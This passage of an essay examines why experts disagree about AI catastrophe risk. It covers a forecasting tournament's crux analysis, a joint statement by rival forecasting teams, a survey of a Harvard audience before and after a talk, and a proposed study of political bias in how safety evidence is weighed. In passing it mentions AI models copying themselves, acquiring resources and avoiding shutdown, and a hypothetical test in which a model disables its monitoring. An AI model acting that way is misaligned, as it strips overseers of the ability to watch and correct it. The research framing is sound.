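| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small convergence came from argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups seem to have understood each other fairly well. When each listed the other's best arguments, the lists largely matched what the other side had written. This was a weaker test than Caplan's, because the organisers compared the lists and did not ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. A few participants said without being asked that their opponents had not understood them.

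#### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger dispute. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

This made it possible to calculate how much two people should expect to disagree once they knew the answer:

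expected gap = chance of yes × gap if yes + chance of no × gap if no

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. A sceptic with the pseudonym Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly change. If it did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. On average, then, learning the answer would bring them about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement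 on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%.

The table gives the median forecasts for some of the questions, with the expected effect on the gap for a typical pair of opponents.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned group | Chance, sceptical group | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 5% narrower |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2% narrower |
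| A major field of AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% | 2% | 1% narrower |
| One US party's supporters are twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% | None |
| Adoption of AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | 65% | 15% | 7% wider |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 10% wider |

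The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if AI became a partisan issue. If Muehlhauser's policies came into force, everyone in the concerned group would be less worried, while the median sceptic's estimate would stay the same. The two groups may have different priors about what regulation achieves, or the sceptics may have thought the risk too small for policy to make much difference.

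Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, each group would learn the most from one about its own kind of expert. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would raise their median estimate of extinction risk to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether alignment researchers would halve theirs, a change that would make no difference to the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect experts they trust to change their minds only if important new evidence appears. That is reasonable, but loyalty to one's side would produce the same answers, and this project could not distinguish the two explanations.

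The small effect of any one crux does not show that the participants were stubborn, because someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. The median sceptic also committed to a tenfold increase, to 1%, in the unlikely case that METR found the dangerous abilities. If METR ever reports such a finding, anyone can check whether the sceptics raise their estimates as they said they would.

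A more practical weakness of the cruxes is that people may not know how they would react. The organisers asked twice about a scenario in which AI kills people in two separate events, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of an eventual catastrophe in that scenario at 37%. The second time, when they had about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's overall estimate.

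#### What remained

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to different expectations about the distant future. Both groups thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, with medians of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly close, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

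They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected differences that went beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species have died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues think that training, personality and social incentives may help explain why people prefer one starting point.

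Political priors would most influence how well someone expects society to respond. Sceptics tended to expect good safeguards, while some of the concerned group expected competition to make companies reckless. Blake complained that the concerned side spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". But Rosenberg and colleagues do not report the participants' politics, and with 11 people in each group they could not have learned much from that information. They also did not give everyone the same new evidence and measure how each person weighed it, so the project can't show whether anyone's judgement was distorted.

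### Agreement between rivals

A later attempt to find short-term disagreements also failed. Members of two rival teams spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, of *AI 2027*, expected AI to transform the world within about a decade. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, of *AI as Normal Technology*, expected gradual change, as happened with electricity and the internet. That November, the two teams published 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

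Both teams agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They also supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and rules requiring leading developers to be open about their safety measures. People with very different threat models can therefore want some of the same rules, which is another reason not to infer someone's estimate of the risk from their views on regulation. These are broad aims, though, and the teams might well have disagreed over the text of a bill.

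They still disagreed about "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan thought building it would require slow learning from the real world. The other team expected progress to speed up sharply once AI could do AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes other claims by Kapoor and Narayanan, including that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them, and that society should give low priority to "speculative" risks. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find.

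In 2025 both sides expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team only narrowly agreed. In November 2026 that team forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier view. So the two sides may now have the short-term disagreement they had looked for. Kapoor and Narayanan have also said that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade, they will accept that their view has failed or is no longer useful.

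### A change of mind is not proof of better judgement

The sceptics and the concerned group hardly changed their views in weeks of argument, while an audience at Harvard changed its views much more in an hour. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

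Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They also became more confident in their answers. The views of people who had heard least about the subject changed the most.

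| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that upward shifts were more likely than downward ones, compared with the hypothesis that both were equally likely. This is good evidence that estimates went up, but it has no bearing on whether they should have. They also treat the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and not merely become confused. That may be so, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident of something false.

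The survey can't show whether the event improved the audience's judgement, because it had no comparison group that heard a sceptic give the main talk and no question whose answer anyone could later check. The audience may have learned something important, since people who have never heard the case for AI risk have good reason to change their estimates when they hear it, and Soares's arguments may be right. But a talk by a confident sceptic might equally have left an audience feeling safer and more certain that they were safe. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event. Afterwards, people who knew less tended to give higher estimates, so the event moved newcomers away from the better-informed people in the room. The experts were only ten people who had chosen to attend, however, so they are a poor standard of accuracy. To find out whether judgement improves, researchers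 have to compare how people treat evidence with how they ought to treat it.

### A study that could test for distortion

Such a study could give researchers identical evidence about AI safety and vary only its political implication. Its 650 participants would be 200 AI safety researchers and 450 AI researchers in other fields, with 150 each from the left, the libertarians and the conservatives.

Two weeks before the main survey, participants would estimate the probability of each step in a threat model, such as a model having a dangerous flaw and a company releasing it anyway. They would also rate how much they would welcome various policies. This would record their priors and policy preferences before they saw any evidence.

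Each participant would then read descriptions of eight safety tests, half with alarming results and half with reassuring ones. In one test, for example, a model might try to switch off its monitoring in 12 of 200 runs. The description would say that supporters of a policy planned to cite this result. That policy, chosen at random for each participant, would be either a federal agency to license AI developers or a ban on federal agencies using such models. Both versions would explain that the team had finished the test before anyone proposed the policy.

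For each test, participants would estimate how likely the result was if the model had the flaw and how likely it was if the model did not. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives their likelihood ratio. If participants give larger ratios when a result supports a policy they welcome than when it supports one they dislike, their judgement is distorted. Their priors can't explain the difference, because the policy has no bearing on whether the model has the flaw. Using each person's preferences also avoids a problem in the immigration experiment, where nobody knew which result the libertarians and social democrats had wanted.

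The sample size follows from how much ratings vary. In the studies by Bowes and colleagues, about a quarter of the variation came from lasting differences between people, and those cancel out when researchers compare each person's ratings with one another. If the same is true here, and four of the eight results support a welcome policy, the standard deviation of each person's bias score would be:

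√(4 × 0.75 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.61 standard deviations of a single rating

Applying the earlier rule for an 80% chance of detection gives these limits:

| Comparison | Smallest bias the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Average bias of the 200 safety researchers | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Average bias of one political group of 150 | 0.14 |
| Difference between two political groups of 150 | 0.20 |
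| Difference between the safety researchers and the other 450 | 0.15 |

These limits are slightly optimistic, because people will differ in how biased they are. If one standard deviation corresponds to a threefold difference in likelihood ratios, a bias of 0.12 standard deviations would make the ratio about 1.14 times as large for a welcome conclusion as for an unwelcome one. The corresponding figure in Thaler's experiment with partisan news was about 1.4, so this study could detect a much weaker bias.

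The study could show whether safety researchers on average favour evidence for policies they like, and whether they do so more than other AI researchers. It could not compare conservative safety researchers with progressive ones. If conservatives are as rare in the field as in AE Studio's survey, finding 150 would mean surveying about 4,700 safety researchers, which is probably more than there are.

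The authors should include someone who thinks politics distorts safety researchers' threat models, someone who doubts it, and an arbiter. To avoid ending like Bowes and colleagues, they would agree beforehand on the smallest bias that matters, perhaps 0.25 standard deviations. If the 95% confidence interval for safety researchers lay entirely below 0.25, the critic would concede that any distortion was too small to matter. If it lay entirely above zero, the defender would concede that some distortion existed. If the estimated bias were 0.12, for example, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.20, both would concede and so agree that the bias is real but small. The analyst would work with scrambled policy labels until both sides had approved the method.

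Participants might guess the purpose after a few tests and correct themselves. Analysing only the first test each person read would check for this, and with all 650 people it would still reveal a bias of about 0.22 standard deviations. The pressures of a researcher's own work are harder to reproduce. People who judge an invented test fairly may be less fair about a result that threatens their funding or their employer. Using real, unpublished evaluations would make the task more lifelike, if the companies and testing organisations that hold them would share them.
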